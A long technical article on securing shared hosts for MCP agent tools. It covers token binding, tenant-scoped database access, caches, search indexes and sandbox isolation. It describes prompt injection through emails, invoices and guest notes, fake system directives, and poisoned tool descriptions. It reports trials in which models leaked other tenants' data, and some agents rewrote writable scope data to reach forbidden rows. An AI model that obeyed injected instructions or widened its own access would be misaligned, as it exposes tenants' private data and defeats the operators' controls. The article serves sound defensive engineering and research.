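Each MCP tool call repeats the method and the tool's name in headers so that a proxy can route it without reading the body, and a server may ask clients to copy some arguments into headers too. A caller could put `lookup_order` in the header and `issue_refund` in the body, so that the proxy applies the looser rule and the server issues the refund. Servers that read the body must therefore reject a request whose headers and body disagree. Older versions of MCP did not require this check, so a proxy that enforces rules on these headers should reject requests that use those versions. Even when the header and body agree, the caller wrote both, so a tenant's name in a tool argument does not prove who the caller is.

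### When somebody steals a token

Access tokens in the standard MCP flow are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. Attackers may steal them from a client's storage or a server's logs. MCP forbids clients from putting tokens in a URL's query string, which often ends up in logs, and advises authorization servers to issue short-lived tokens. Theft is worse on a gateway with a single powerful token. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes how an attacker who obtains an OpenClaw instance's token can take full control of the instance and run code on its machine.

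A sender-constrained token works only for the client that obtained it. There are two standard ways to build one:

- **DPoP** (RFC 9449, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The client creates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client sends a short proof signed with the private key, which covers the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. A thief who copies only the token cannot sign a proof.
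- **Mutual TLS** (RFC 8705). The client presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the authorization server puts the certificate's hash in the token. The host compares the two.

DPoP suits applications on laptops and phones, which can generate keys but rarely have certificates. Its proof does not cover the request's body, a weakness that matters more for MCP than for most services because every MCP tool call is a POST to the same address. A proof captured from an order lookup would also work for a refund while the host still accepts it. The host should keep a list of recently seen proof identifiers and refuse repeats, and all copies of the server have to share this list.

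Mutual TLS suits services that run in data centres and receive certificates automatically. But if a proxy ends the encrypted connection, it must pass the certificate's details to the server behind it in a header and delete any copy of that header sent by the caller.

Neither method helps if an attacker controls the client and can use its private key. An attacker who injects an instruction into a customer's invoice doesn't need to steal anything, since Acme's own client will sign the resulting call.

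DPoP is a finished internet standard, but its place in MCP isn't settled. The maintainers' August post on their plans (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists finalising its use in MCP as a priority and assigns mutual TLS to a separate working group. MCP does allow a client and server to agree on their own authentication methods, so an operator can already use DPoP or mutual TLS with tenants whose software supports it. For other tenants, the main protection is tokens that expire within minutes.

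### Agents that work without a person

Acme may want its agent to sort refund requests overnight, but MCP's standard flow assumes that somebody is at a browser to log in. According to the roadmap in Model Context Protocol (2026), last updated on 16 November, existing servers use pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens instead. The host can't tell from a pasted key which program is using it, and the key still works after somebody copies it.

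Workload identity replaces the pasted key with a token from the platform that runs the program. The cloud service or cluster that started Acme's agent signs a short-lived token identifying the agent. An authorization server that trusts the platform's signing key then exchanges that token for an access token. Services inside the host also need such identities, so that the order database can recognise the refund service by something more reliable than its network address.

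Whoever runs the platform can create these identities. On a rented service, that is usually the host operator, so one of its administrators could start another program under the name of Acme's agent. The platform also cannot distinguish between callers within a single workload. If both companies' agents run inside one gateway process, they share one identity, and its token does not show whether Acme's agent or Birch's made a call. Separate cells avoid this because each can have its own identity.

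When a program acts for an employee, the host needs to identify both. One approach, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), uses the company's existing login system. The employee logs in to the AI application once. The application then asks Acme's identity provider for a signed assertion addressed to the tool host's authorization server, and exchanges it there for an access token. The provider issues the assertion only if Acme's policy allows it. Model Context Protocol adopted this pattern as an extension so that employees don't have to connect each service by hand and administrators can control which MCP servers the company uses. The same August post describes the extension as stable. To support it, the operator has to run an authorization server that trusts each tenant's identity provider, and apply the table tying issuers to tenants there too.

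### Standards for agent identity in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the RFCs, is still working on ID-JAG. Its OAuth working group reached the fourth version of the draft on 21 May, according to *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026), which also dates MCP's proposal for workload identity to 5 December 2025. An OpenID Foundation (2026) community group proposed an event to test whether different vendors' MCP clients and servers work together under the extension. Other drafts have less backing. *DID-Based Service Discovery, Authentication, and Authorization Framework for MCP Agents* (Xu, 2026), one engineer's submission that does not represent an IETF position, proposes decentralised identifiers that clients and servers would publish themselves.

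The NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues sets no requirements for hosts. MCP's maintainers plan to combine workload identity, ID-JAG and token exchange (a standard way to swap one token for another), in coordination with the IETF's OAuth and workload identity groups. They have moved their next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and describe the roadmap as current thinking rather than a commitment. An operator that needs overnight agents before that release has to agree on a method with each tenant.

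## Keeping each request inside its own tenant's data

Once the host knows that a call comes from a manager at Acme, it has to decide which rows of the order database the call may touch. Many services that hold several customers' data let the caller name the customer. A tool built this way takes a tenant argument:

```json
{
  "name": "list_orders",
  "arguments": { "tenant": "acme-retail", "status": "refund_requested" }
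}
```

The server looks up which tenants the caller may access, refuses the call if `acme-retail` is not among them, and otherwise returns that tenant's rows. Baig and colleagues call this pattern parameter-mediated authorization. It works for ordinary software because the source code determines which tenant a program names, so an attacker has to change the code or steal the program's credential to name a different one. When a model fills in the tenant name, text in a customer's email can be enough to change it.

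The server's check still keeps Acme's agent out of Birch's data, because no Acme credential covers Birch. The trouble starts when one credential covers several tenants. Suppose Acme has three subsidiaries, Retail, Parts and Export, whose staff may not see each other's orders, so the host treats each subsidiary as a tenant. The manager who approves refunds is entitled to all three. Baig and colleagues express the data that one successful injection can reach as a union:

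```text
Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t)   over every tenant t in E(p)
```

Here p is the principal, E(p) is the set of tenants p is entitled to, and Rows(t) is all of tenant t's data. If Retail has 12,000 orders, Parts 5,000 and Export 3,000, the manager's agent can reach 20,000 orders, although the refund concerns one Retail order. A line in a Retail customer's email could make the agent list Export's customers, and the server's rules would allow it.

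The union also includes Birch if the tools query the database through one account that belongs to the host. Oracle says of its own database tools for MCP that when every request connects as the same privileged account, the database cannot identify which user sent the query, and that account becomes the security boundary. Oracle's demonstration passes the signed-in user's identity to the database, so the same prompt, tool and SQL return different expense claims to different people.

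### Tools without a tenant argument

Baig and colleagues begin their remedy by deleting the argument. The tool that lists orders then has a schema like this one:

```json
{
  "name": "list_orders",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "status": { "type": "string" },
      "limit": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

Even if the model follows an injected instruction, it cannot specify which tenant's orders it wants in a valid call. The server takes the scope only from the signed token it has already verified. Google's *AuthServices* describes a similar feature in its database toolbox, which replaces a parameter's value with a field from the caller's identity token. In an example from Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases*, the `tenantId` parameter comes from the token's `tenant_id` field.

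Reading the scope from a token takes some care. In the system that Baig and colleagues built, the token lists groups with names such as `/tenants/12/manager`. Their parser first used a Python pattern that accepts digits from any script, so a group name written with Arabic-Indic digits gave access to the same tenant as its ordinary spelling, although an administrator would have read them as different groups. The parser now accepts only the digits 0 to 9, without leading zeros. It also rejects any token that contains a malformed grant, because skipping the grant would silently reduce the user's access, and staff would mistake that for an ordinary fault.

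Deleting the argument does not by itself reduce the 20,000 orders the manager can reach. Scope confinement, the goal Baig and colleagues set, requires only that every returned row belong to some tenant in E(p). For a person with several tenants, their design offers a separate tool that lists the permitted ones, and the server checks the agent's choice against that list. An injected instruction could steer that choice too. Acme gets a smaller set only if the manager picks Retail in the application's own interface, outside the model, and the authorization server then issues a token for Retail alone. E(p) then contains one tenant, with 12,000 orders. A manager who wants to compare the subsidiaries needs a broader token for that task, and should get it deliberately.

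### Where to apply the filter

A tool still has to turn the scope into a filter on its query. If every tool adds its own filter, 40 tools that read 25 tables give developers up to 1,000 places to forget one. A forgotten filter produces no error and returns other tenants' rows. There are three common ways to move the filter below the tools:

- **Row-level security.** The database applies a policy to every query on a table and compares each row's tenant with the scope set for the connection. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have this built in.
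- **Restricted views.** The application's database account can read only views, which join each table to the caller's scope. It has no right to read the tables themselves. Baig and colleagues designed such views for MySQL, which lacks row-level security.
- **A single query builder.** One module in the application constructs every query and always adds the filter. The function that runs queries accepts only objects from that module and rejects plain SQL text.

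Views also suit agents that write their own SQL. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views* describes PostgreSQL views that take a user's identity as a parameter. They are intended for applications where a model translates a question such as "Show my orders" into a query. The query can read only the columns listed in the view and the rows associated with that user.

The three differ most in what happens after a mistake:

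| Where the filter is | A developer forgets it | Code reaches the database by another route |
|---|---|---|
| In each tool | Other tenants' rows, with no error | Every tenant's rows |
| Row-level security | The database filters anyway | No rows, if nothing has set a scope |
| Restricted views | The view filters anyway | The database refuses to read the table |
| Single query builder | The program stops with an error | Every tenant's rows |

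The builder turns a silent leak into a crash, but its database account can still read every tenant's data, so a maintenance script that opens its own connection would see Acme's and Birch's orders together. PostgreSQL's row-level security exempts a table's owner by default, so the tools must log in under a different account. Baig and colleagues point out that SQL Server can make a connection's scope read-only, while on MySQL any code that has the connection can change it. Row-level security is the better choice for two competitors on one database, though a builder makes sense when the operator is not allowed to change the database.

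It is easy to forget to filter joined tables. A query that filters orders by tenant and joins them to a customer table can still return another tenant's customer record if an order points to one. This could happen if Acme and Birch shared one customer registry. In the hotel database that Baig and colleagues studied, about two fifths of the relationships between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once. The worst crossed in 15.72% of rows, and every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. Their builder therefore adds the tenant condition to each joined table.

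Shared database connections cause a similar leak. Applications usually keep a pool of open connections and lend one to each request. If a connection is still scoped to Acme when Birch's request borrows it, Birch reads Acme's rows even though the query is correct. The team avoided this by opening a new connection for each request, which they had assumed was fast. They measured it at 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query, although a VPN on the path inflated the figure. They now think a pool that resets the scope each time it lends a connection would be better, but they have not built one.

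### The 373-trial comparison

Baig and colleagues also tested how much the tool's schema changes what an agent can reach. They gave agents a hotel-operations task and a tool server that alone held the database credentials. The user behind each agent was entitled to three hotels and was working in one. Across 373 trials they used eight model configurations from five providers, reached the tools through either a command line or MCP, and compared three arms:

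- The tool takes a hotel argument, and the server correctly checks it against the user's entitlement.
- The tool has no hotel argument, and the session sets the scope to the working hotel.
- The tool takes the argument as in the first arm, and a standing instruction tells the agent never to retrieve another hotel's data.

Some requests were harmless controls. Others gave a plausible business reason for wanting another hotel's figures, posed as a privileged system directive, or hid an instruction in a guest note that the tool returned. The team counted a leak when the server's log showed rows from another hotel, whatever the agent said it had done, and first removed entries that the log had credited to the wrong trial. The plausible business request gave these results:

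| Arm | Trials | Agents seen trying to read another hotel | Requests the tool served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel argument, checked | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Hotel argument plus instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |

With a checked argument, the tool served every attempt, which amounted to 63% of all trials (95% confidence interval 48% to 76%). Several agents noted that the request raised an authorisation question but supplied the data anyway. The 24 attempts counted in the arm without the argument are a minimum, because an MCP call there cannot express the forbidden request, so attempts to make it that way cannot be counted. In 12 of that arm's 56 trials, the agent still obtained another hotel's rows by changing scope data that the test setup had left writable, so the design fails wherever an agent can rewrite its own scope.

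The arm with only an instruction had no leaks, with an upper confidence bound of 10% on the leak rate. This result describes how the models behaved in those trials, so it could change with the wording or the model. The arm included only Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models. The GPT-5.6 models had refused all 15 of the same requests without any instruction, so the evidence that the instruction helps comes from Claude, which leaked in 18 of 18 trials without it and 0 of 18 with it. That is a large effect, but the upper bound on Claude's leak rate with the instruction is still about 18%.

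The blunter attacks divided the models sharply. These are the results for the arm with a checked hotel argument, where an obedient model could succeed:

| Model | Fake system directive | Instruction in a guest note | Both together, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0% to 13% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 34% to 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 59% to 86% |
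| GPT-5.6 (three tiers) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 11% |

Two small open models ran only four of these trials between them, one of which leaked. In total, 46 of 132 trials leaked, or 35% (27% to 43%). OpenAI's models ranged from obeying every fake directive to obeying none, so a host that relied on the model for isolation could gain or lose that isolation when a tenant changed models.

The same attacks caused no leaks in 108 trials across the other two arms, which Baig and colleagues take as evidence that the interface withstands blatant injection. But all 108 trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had also resisted every blatant attack when the argument was available, so the trials provide little evidence for either defence. The case for removing the argument rests on the business requests and on the fact that the tool could not accept another hotel's name.

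### Query speed and the production system

Moving the filter into the database can make queries much slower. With one tenant in scope, the database compares a column with a value and uses its index to jump to the right rows. The Acme manager's scope is a set, and the obvious way to test whether a row belongs to a set hides the column inside a function, so the database walks through the whole index. Baig and colleagues compared two ways to write the condition for three tenants on a large table:

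```sql
-- tests every index entry: 5,781 ms
WHERE JSON_CONTAINS(@scope, CAST(orders.tenant_id AS JSON))

-- looks up each tenant in turn: 101 ms
JOIN JSON_TABLE(@scope, '$[*]' COLUMNS (t INT PATH '$')) AS s
  ON orders.tenant_id = s.t
```

Rewriting the condition made the query 57 times faster, bringing its time close to the 81 milliseconds it takes with a list of tenants written directly into the SQL. The rewrite only helps if the tenant column has an index, and about a fifth of the audited tables had none.

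The production system uses the query builder, whose speed depended on the number of tenants in scope:

| Tenants in scope | Query builder, median | Query form used by the views, median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 ms | 186 ms |
| 3 | 444 ms | 383 ms |
| 10 | 1,065 ms | 892 ms |
| 15 | 10,005 ms | not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 ms | 1,549 ms |

Between 10 and 15 tenants, MySQL switched from the tenant index to another query plan. Most of the builder's extra time at three tenants came from a filter that hides deleted records, for which the database had no suitable combined index. The team thinks adding one would also remove the jump, but could not test this because its copy of the database was read-only. The weaker protection was therefore also slower, partly for reasons unrelated to isolation. An operator should check the indexes against the queries the builder writes before deciding that isolation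 is too slow.

Three of the four people who wrote *The Stochastic Deputy* work for Fandaqah, the company that runs the hotel system. Their evaluation is favourable on isolation but also reports gaps. Of 228 automated checks, 225 passed. In the other three, the system correctly refused bad input but returned a different error label from the one expected. Source code analysis found that every tool reached the database through the builder. Queries for one real user against every permitted table returned no rows outside that user's tenants, and the live server refused seven requests with missing, forged or altered credentials.

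The team tested with only one user and did not check whether the live server accepts a valid token. They ran the restricted views only on a local copy, because changing the production database needs approval. They found a busy table in which more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant recorded. The filter hides those rows from everybody, which is safe but makes totals wrong, and a support agent at Acme could wrongly tell a customer that no order exists. The study did not compare the design with a competing one on the same data.

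### State that the model carries between calls

A filter on the order table does not cover state that the host keeps elsewhere, such as a half-finished batch of refunds. Now that MCP has dropped sessions, the model carries handles to such state. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, argues that they had never held state reliably. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, so state was lost between calls. Most desktop programs opened one session at launch and kept it, so every conversation in the window shared state.

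A session also allowed only one of each resource, such as a batch or a browser. If Acme's agent starts several sub-agents to work through one batch of refunds, they should share the batch, but each needs its own browser. With handles, the agent gives them all the same batch handle and lets each create a browser. Alexander reports a survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. It found that 90% did not refer to session identifiers and 2.5% stored application state under them.

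The objection is that a handle turns up in chat logs, copied text and the prompts of sub-agents, and anyone who finds it may be able to use it. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, welcomes the change but warns tool developers against letting an identifier become a "magic token with unlimited power". A similar problem has already appeared in A2A, a protocol through which agents talk to each other. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), its specification lets any authenticated client that knows a conversation's identifier start a new task inside it. The reply then draws on what another client said earlier, including approvals and business data. If Acme's and Birch's agents shared an A2A service, Birch could use a leaked identifier to get replies based on Acme's conversation.

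Alexander replies that a handle should work like the address of a Google document, which identifies the document but does not grant access to it, because the server checks the caller's identity along with the handle on every call. Alexander adds that sessions were no safer, and the official Python library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) accepted a session identifier from any authenticated caller. MCP's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends, but does not require, storing state under a key that combines the handle with the user's identifier from the verified token.

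On a shared host, the key also needs the token's issuer:

```text
https://login.acme.example | employee-17 | batch_7f3a9c
```

With this key, Birch's agent gets "not found" even if it sends Acme's exact handle. The key also keeps out the employee's colleagues, so if several people work on a batch, the host should record Acme as the owner and check each colleague's permission. Random handles are still useful in case a tool skips the check. A server without authentication can rely only on random handles, and Alexander advises giving them at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

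When an MCP tool has to ask the user something midway, the server can pass its state to the client as a block of text called the request state, which the client sends back with the answer. In an example from Model Context Protocol, this text is only encoded and contains a step number and the names of three files to delete, so anyone could decode it, change the names and send it back. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) explains that the specification therefore requires servers to protect the text against tampering whenever it affects authorisation or business logic. The specification only recommends binding the text to one principal, one original request and an expiry time. A host whose users do not trust each other should make all three compulsory, or Birch could send back a valid block that the server had issued to Acme.

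### Cached lists and documents

An agent usually fetches the list of available tools before it calls one, and a proxy can save time by keeping a copy. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have had to label each list, and each document they serve, with a cache scope. MCP's *Caching* (2026) defines two scopes. A proxy may give a "public" response to any user, but may reuse a "private" one only for the same authorisation context, so each access token needs its own copy.

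A wrong label can leak data without any fault in the database. Suppose the operator includes the names of Acme's approvers and its spending limits in the description of Acme's refund tool. If the server labels the tool list public, the proxy may send it to Birch, even though Acme's client had to authenticate to get it. The specification warns about this and says that servers must not rely on the label alone for access control. A check that runs only in the server will not stop the leak, because the proxy may answer from its cached copy without contacting the server.

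*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the design record for this feature, makes the label mandatory because no default would be safe for older servers. Yet according to a comment in its schema, a missing label means "public". Servers that use older versions of MCP do not send the label, so a proxy that follows the comment could share their private lists. The operator should configure the proxy to treat a missing label as private. Similarly, for new servers, the official Python library labels every result private and immediately out of date unless the developer chooses otherwise (Model Context Protocol, *Caching hints*).

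A tenant can also attack others through a shared cache by uploading a tool description that contains hidden instructions, which the cache then delivers to other tenants' agents. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes this attack and recommends including the tenant's identifier in each cache key, so that a request from Acme never returns something Birch uploaded. Tool call results have no cache scope, so a proxy should not store them.

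### Shared search indexes

Agents often find documents by searching an index that ranks passages by how closely they match a question, regardless of who owns each passage. If Acme and Birch share an index, and an Acme employee asks about refunds for damaged pumps, the best match may be in Birch's internal policy. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) states that a safe search must return a document only if it is relevant to the query and a policy permits the user to read it.

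Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat built an index of 300 documents for three invented tenants and sent it 300 ordinary queries in which a user from one tenant asked for another's documents. Without an access check, 98% to 100% of these queries returned another tenant's text, because nothing in the index prevented it. With the check, none did. The team also tried 90 prompt injections. Between 62% and 80% retrieved other tenants' text from the unprotected index, and none did from the protected one, because the check does not depend on the prompt.

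The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly to contact the authentication server, while the model took seconds to answer. In these tests, the check worked equally well whether the client or the server ran the agent's loop. But a client that runs the loop can skip the protected search and call an unprotected one, so the server has to run the check.

When the check runs also matters. If the index first finds the closest passages and then discards those the user may not read, nothing leaks, but the user's own documents can disappear from the results. Arceo and Narsing found that the share of passages belonging in the top five that survived this process was 100% at 100 passages, 10% at 1,000 and 0.2% at 50,000, because other tenants' text had filled the list before the filter ran. An Acme employee would see an empty result and might conclude that Acme has no refund policy. Arceo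 and Narsing recommend databases that apply the tenant filter during the search. Separate indexes for Acme and Birch also avoid the problem, and a cell for each company provides them automatically.

Filtering works only if each document is labeled with the right owner. The host should take the owner from the uploader's credential, never from a field in the upload. Otherwise, Birch could label a document as Acme's and use it to put instructions for Acme's agent in Acme's search results.

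The architecture that Arceo and Narsing propose still shares the language model between tenants because, they argue, the model receives only text that has passed the check. They exclude attacks that extract information from timing or caches. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes one such attack. Some model services reuse computation when two prompts begin with the same text, which can reveal to one user that another has recently sent a similar prompt. Birch could use this to test guesses about what Acme's agent is working on. The operator can prevent this by turning off reuse between tenants, but the service must then repeat the computation.

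## Isolating the processes that run tools

The tenant filter on the order database only restricts code that has to go through it. Acme's invoice script opens files that strangers send, and the agent may write a new script for each task. If a malicious PDF exploits the library that reads it, or the agent follows an injected instruction, an outsider can run a program on the operator's machine. If that program can read the memory of the process that holds the database password, it can skip the filter and read everyone's orders. The operator therefore has to treat every tool process as hostile and decide what separates it from the rest of the machine.

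Rules inside the agent's process do not provide that separation. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four open-source agents, including OpenClaw. All four enforce file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that handles untrusted input, so an attacker who takes over that code also controls the rules. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, describe a similar weakness in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine shares a process with the agents it governs. Such an engine can inspect a tool's arguments, but the tool can start a child process that does things not specified in those arguments.

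### What an attacker has to break

Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, send packets and start other programs. They make these requests through system calls, of which Linux has several hundred. Methods of isolating a tool differ mainly in how much of the kernel the tool can still reach.

The boundary with the least overhead is a separate operating-system user for each tenant. Acme's scripts run under one account and Birch's under another, and the kernel stops each from opening the other's private files. An attacker can get past this boundary through one file with careless permissions, or through a kernel flaw that turns an ordinary account into an administrator. The two accounts also share the temporary directory, the list of running programs and the network address. Linux has features that let an ordinary program give up some of its access before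 it runs untrusted code, and *Sandlock* (2026) builds a sandbox from them. This sandbox helps separate one Acme task from another, but Acme and Birch would still depend on the same kernel.

A container isolates processes with four kernel features. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the process list. Control groups cap the memory and processor time the group can use. Capabilities divide an administrator's authority into separate powers, such as changing network settings, and a careful operator drops all of them. A system-call filter blocks calls the program doesn't need. To escape, an attacker has to exploit either the kernel, through a call the filter permits, or the runtime that sets up the container, usually runc. All containers on a server share one kernel, so a single flaw in it can compromise every tenant there, as *Aquifer* (2026) points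 out.

gVisor, an open-source project that Google started, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that receives the tool's system calls and carries out most of them itself. A helper process opens files for it. An attacker has to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host kernel that the Sentry's few remaining calls can trigger. Acme and Birch still share the host kernel, but their scripts cannot call it directly.

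A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the emulated hardware removed. Each one runs its own guest kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel controls only their own virtual machine. To reach another tenant, they need a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the process that provides the virtual disk and network card, or in the parts of the host kernel that serve virtual machines. One of those parts is KVM, which lets Linux use the processor's virtualisation features. Amazon wrote a small monitor called Firecracker for its Lambda service. Its helper program, the jailer, strips the monitor of its privileges, so an attacker who takes over the monitor must still escape the jailer's restrictions. Kata Containers runs ordinary container images inside small virtual machines and can use Firecracker to do so.

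With separate machines, an attacker who controls Birch's script has to cross the network or steal an administrator's login to reach another company's machine. The companies share only the network and the people who run it, unless the machines are virtual machines on one physical server.

### What each boundary costs

| Boundary | Start-up | Extra memory | Effect on running work |
|---|---|---|---|
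| Operating-system user | Milliseconds | Almost none | Almost none |
| Container (Docker with runc) | 0.57 s | Small | The baseline for the rows below |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | Small and mostly fixed | None on computation, large on frequent system calls |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 s | About 120 MiB, including the guest system | None on computation |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s for a container, under 0.125 s for the virtual machine alone | Under 5 MB, without the guest's own memory | Half speed in one test, probably from its configuration |
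| Conventional virtual machine | Seconds | Hundreds of megabytes | Depends on the emulated hardware |

The container start-up times come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025). The developers of Edera, a competing system, timed complete container starts on an eight-core server and averaged five runs, with the container images already on disk. Firecracker's developers give much lower figures of 125 milliseconds and 5 MB in their design paper, *Firecracker*. The times don't conflict, because the 125 milliseconds covers only the boot of a minimal virtual machine, while the times in *Goldilocks Isolation* cover everything up to a running container. The memory figures differ for a similar reason, since the 120 MiB that Kubernetes' *Pod Overhead* uses as an example for Kata with Firecracker includes the guest operating system. The figures for conventional virtual machines come from Fly.io's *What Is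 a Firecracker microVM?*.

Once running, Docker, gVisor and Kata were within half a per cent of each other in Edera's prime-number test. Firecracker reached half their speed, which the developers attributed to the software around it not using all four virtual processors. In a web-server test, gVisor took 220 milliseconds and Docker took 15. Edera competes with gVisor, but gVisor's *Performance Guide* describes the same pattern. Computation is not slowed, but programs that do little besides make system calls, such as small web servers and in-memory databases, are slowed heavily. Most of the guide's measurements use an old, slow way of intercepting system calls, so they overstate the current slowdown.

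An agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, which makes this overhead easier to accept. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, which added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower, while a model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Acme's script reads one invoice and does some arithmetic, so nobody at Acme would notice the difference. They would notice the 1.9 or 2.4 seconds it takes to start a virtual machine if the agent started a new one for each of twenty short steps.

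Platforms avoid most of that wait by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a virtual machine that has already started. Linux can create a new process quickly by sharing an existing one's memory, but *Aquifer* explains that this shortcut isn't enough for virtual machines, because each needs its own processors, network card and disk. *Readie* (2026) chooses snapshots with the libraries a script is likely to need already loaded in memory.

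gVisor has another cost, because it reimplements Linux and some programs notice the differences. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 software test cases under both gVisor and plain runc. At first 85.18% passed under gVisor, against 86.78% under runc. One bug kept a terminal program busy at 96.6% of a processor core while it did nothing, and a missing system call broke a file-synchronisation tool. After Tencent's fixes, gVisor reached 86.91%. Many of the remaining failures came from the tests themselves, which fail about 13% of the time under runc too. This is strong evidence that ordinary code runs correctly under gVisor, but it does not measure how well gVisor resists attack, since every sandbox belonged to Tencent.

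Tan and colleagues chose gVisor over microVMs partly because microVMs need physical servers, while gVisor runs inside rented virtual machines at lower cost. For the service Acme and Birch rent, running each script in its own microVM is the better choice if the operator has physical servers. If it has only rented virtual machines, gVisor is a reasonable substitute. A plain container is not enough, because the tenants are competitors who run whatever code they choose.

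### OpenClaw's container profile and isolation ladder

Fleet, the OpenClaw tool that creates cells, starts each one as a hardened container. The container has the resource limits and separate network described earlier, and the process inside runs as an ordinary user. Fleet also stores the key that encrypts the cell's saved logins in a different directory from the cell's other files.

In the same document, OpenClaw's maintainers recommend the hardened container for tenants who trust the operator and the host. For riskier workloads, they suggest running the cells under gVisor or Kata Containers, or in microVMs. For tenants who do not trust the same operator, they suggest the separately administered machines described earlier.

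An operator could easily misread one setting. Fleet has a `--runtime` option, but it only chooses between Docker and Podman, the two programs that manage containers. It does not choose what isolates them. To get gVisor, the operator has to configure Docker or Podman itself. For a single script, an equivalent command looks like this:

```bash
docker run --rm --runtime=runsc \
  --user 1000 --cap-drop=ALL --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
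  --pids-limit=256 --memory=512m --cpus=1 \
  --network=none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  -v /jobs/acme-7f3a:/job invoice-tools python /job/script.py
```

The first line selects gVisor, whose runtime is called `runsc`, and deletes the container afterwards. The second removes the script's administrator powers and prevents it from regaining them. The third stops a runaway script from using up the resources Birch needs. The fourth cuts off the network and makes everything read-only except a temporary directory. The script can write only there and in the directory for this job.

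### What commercial platforms use

Firecracker and gVisor are the most common choices among companies that sell sandboxes for agents. According to *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, a personal newsletter (manveerc, 2026), Google's Agent Sandbox and the cloud company Modal use gVisor, while E2B, Vercel Sandbox and AWS Lambda use Firecracker. *Tracekit Box* (2026) confirms that E2B uses Firecracker and describes two lighter designs. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime confines a local agent with operating-system features and a network proxy, and NVIDIA's OpenShell checks each outbound request against a policy.

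A platform can build on Firecracker and still run a whole company's sessions in one microVM, or pass a used microVM to the next customer. *Tracekit Box* gives every agent job its own microVM because Firecracker starts fast enough for this and lets the host choose which communication channels the guest gets. Acme should ask a provider whether each virtual machine serves one job, one user or one company, what happens to it afterwards, and whether the agent itself runs inside it or only the agent's scripts do.

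A host contains more than scripts. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) run OpenClaw and two other agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, with the chat server and the models in sandboxes of their own. Their demonstration shows that OpenClaw runs under gVisor. But sandboxing doesn't help every component. According to the gVisor guide, a sandbox adds little protection to a trusted database, because the data an attacker wants is already inside it.

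### Escape flaws by layer

Researchers have recently found ways to escape both containers and microVMs, and the fix depends on where the flaw is. Three runc flaws allowed full container breakouts, according to the maintainers' notice on the Openwall security mailing list (2025), and CIRCL lists the fixed versions. In May 2026, AWS (2026) was tracking a family of kernel flaws that let a local user gain administrator privileges, and it advised customers to install kernel updates as they appeared. Root.cz's *Januscape* and Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* list the kernel versions that fix two flaws reachable from inside virtual machines. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw in Firecracker itself, and SUSE lists the fixed versions.

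| Layer | Flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Container runtime | Three runc flaws, including CVE-2025-31133 | runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| Host kernel, shared by all containers | The "copy.fail" and "DirtyFrag" family | The distribution's kernel updates |
| Host kernel, KVM | Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 | Linux 6.12.95, 6.18.38 or 7.1.3, or the repaired release of an older series |
| Host kernel, network code that serves virtual machines | PwnEscape, CVE-2026-99999 | Linux 6.12.113, 6.18.57 or 7.2.11, or the repaired release of an older series |
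| Virtual machine monitor | CVE-2026-5747 in Firecracker | Firecracker 1.14.4 or 1.15.1 |

Each kernel number is the first fixed version in its series. A host on Linux 6.12.95 has the Januscape fix but is still exposed to PwnEscape, so an operator that patched in July had to patch again in October. Gerke adds that the developer responsible for the PwnEscape patch regards it as an extra safeguard, and that a broader check of incoming packets is to follow.

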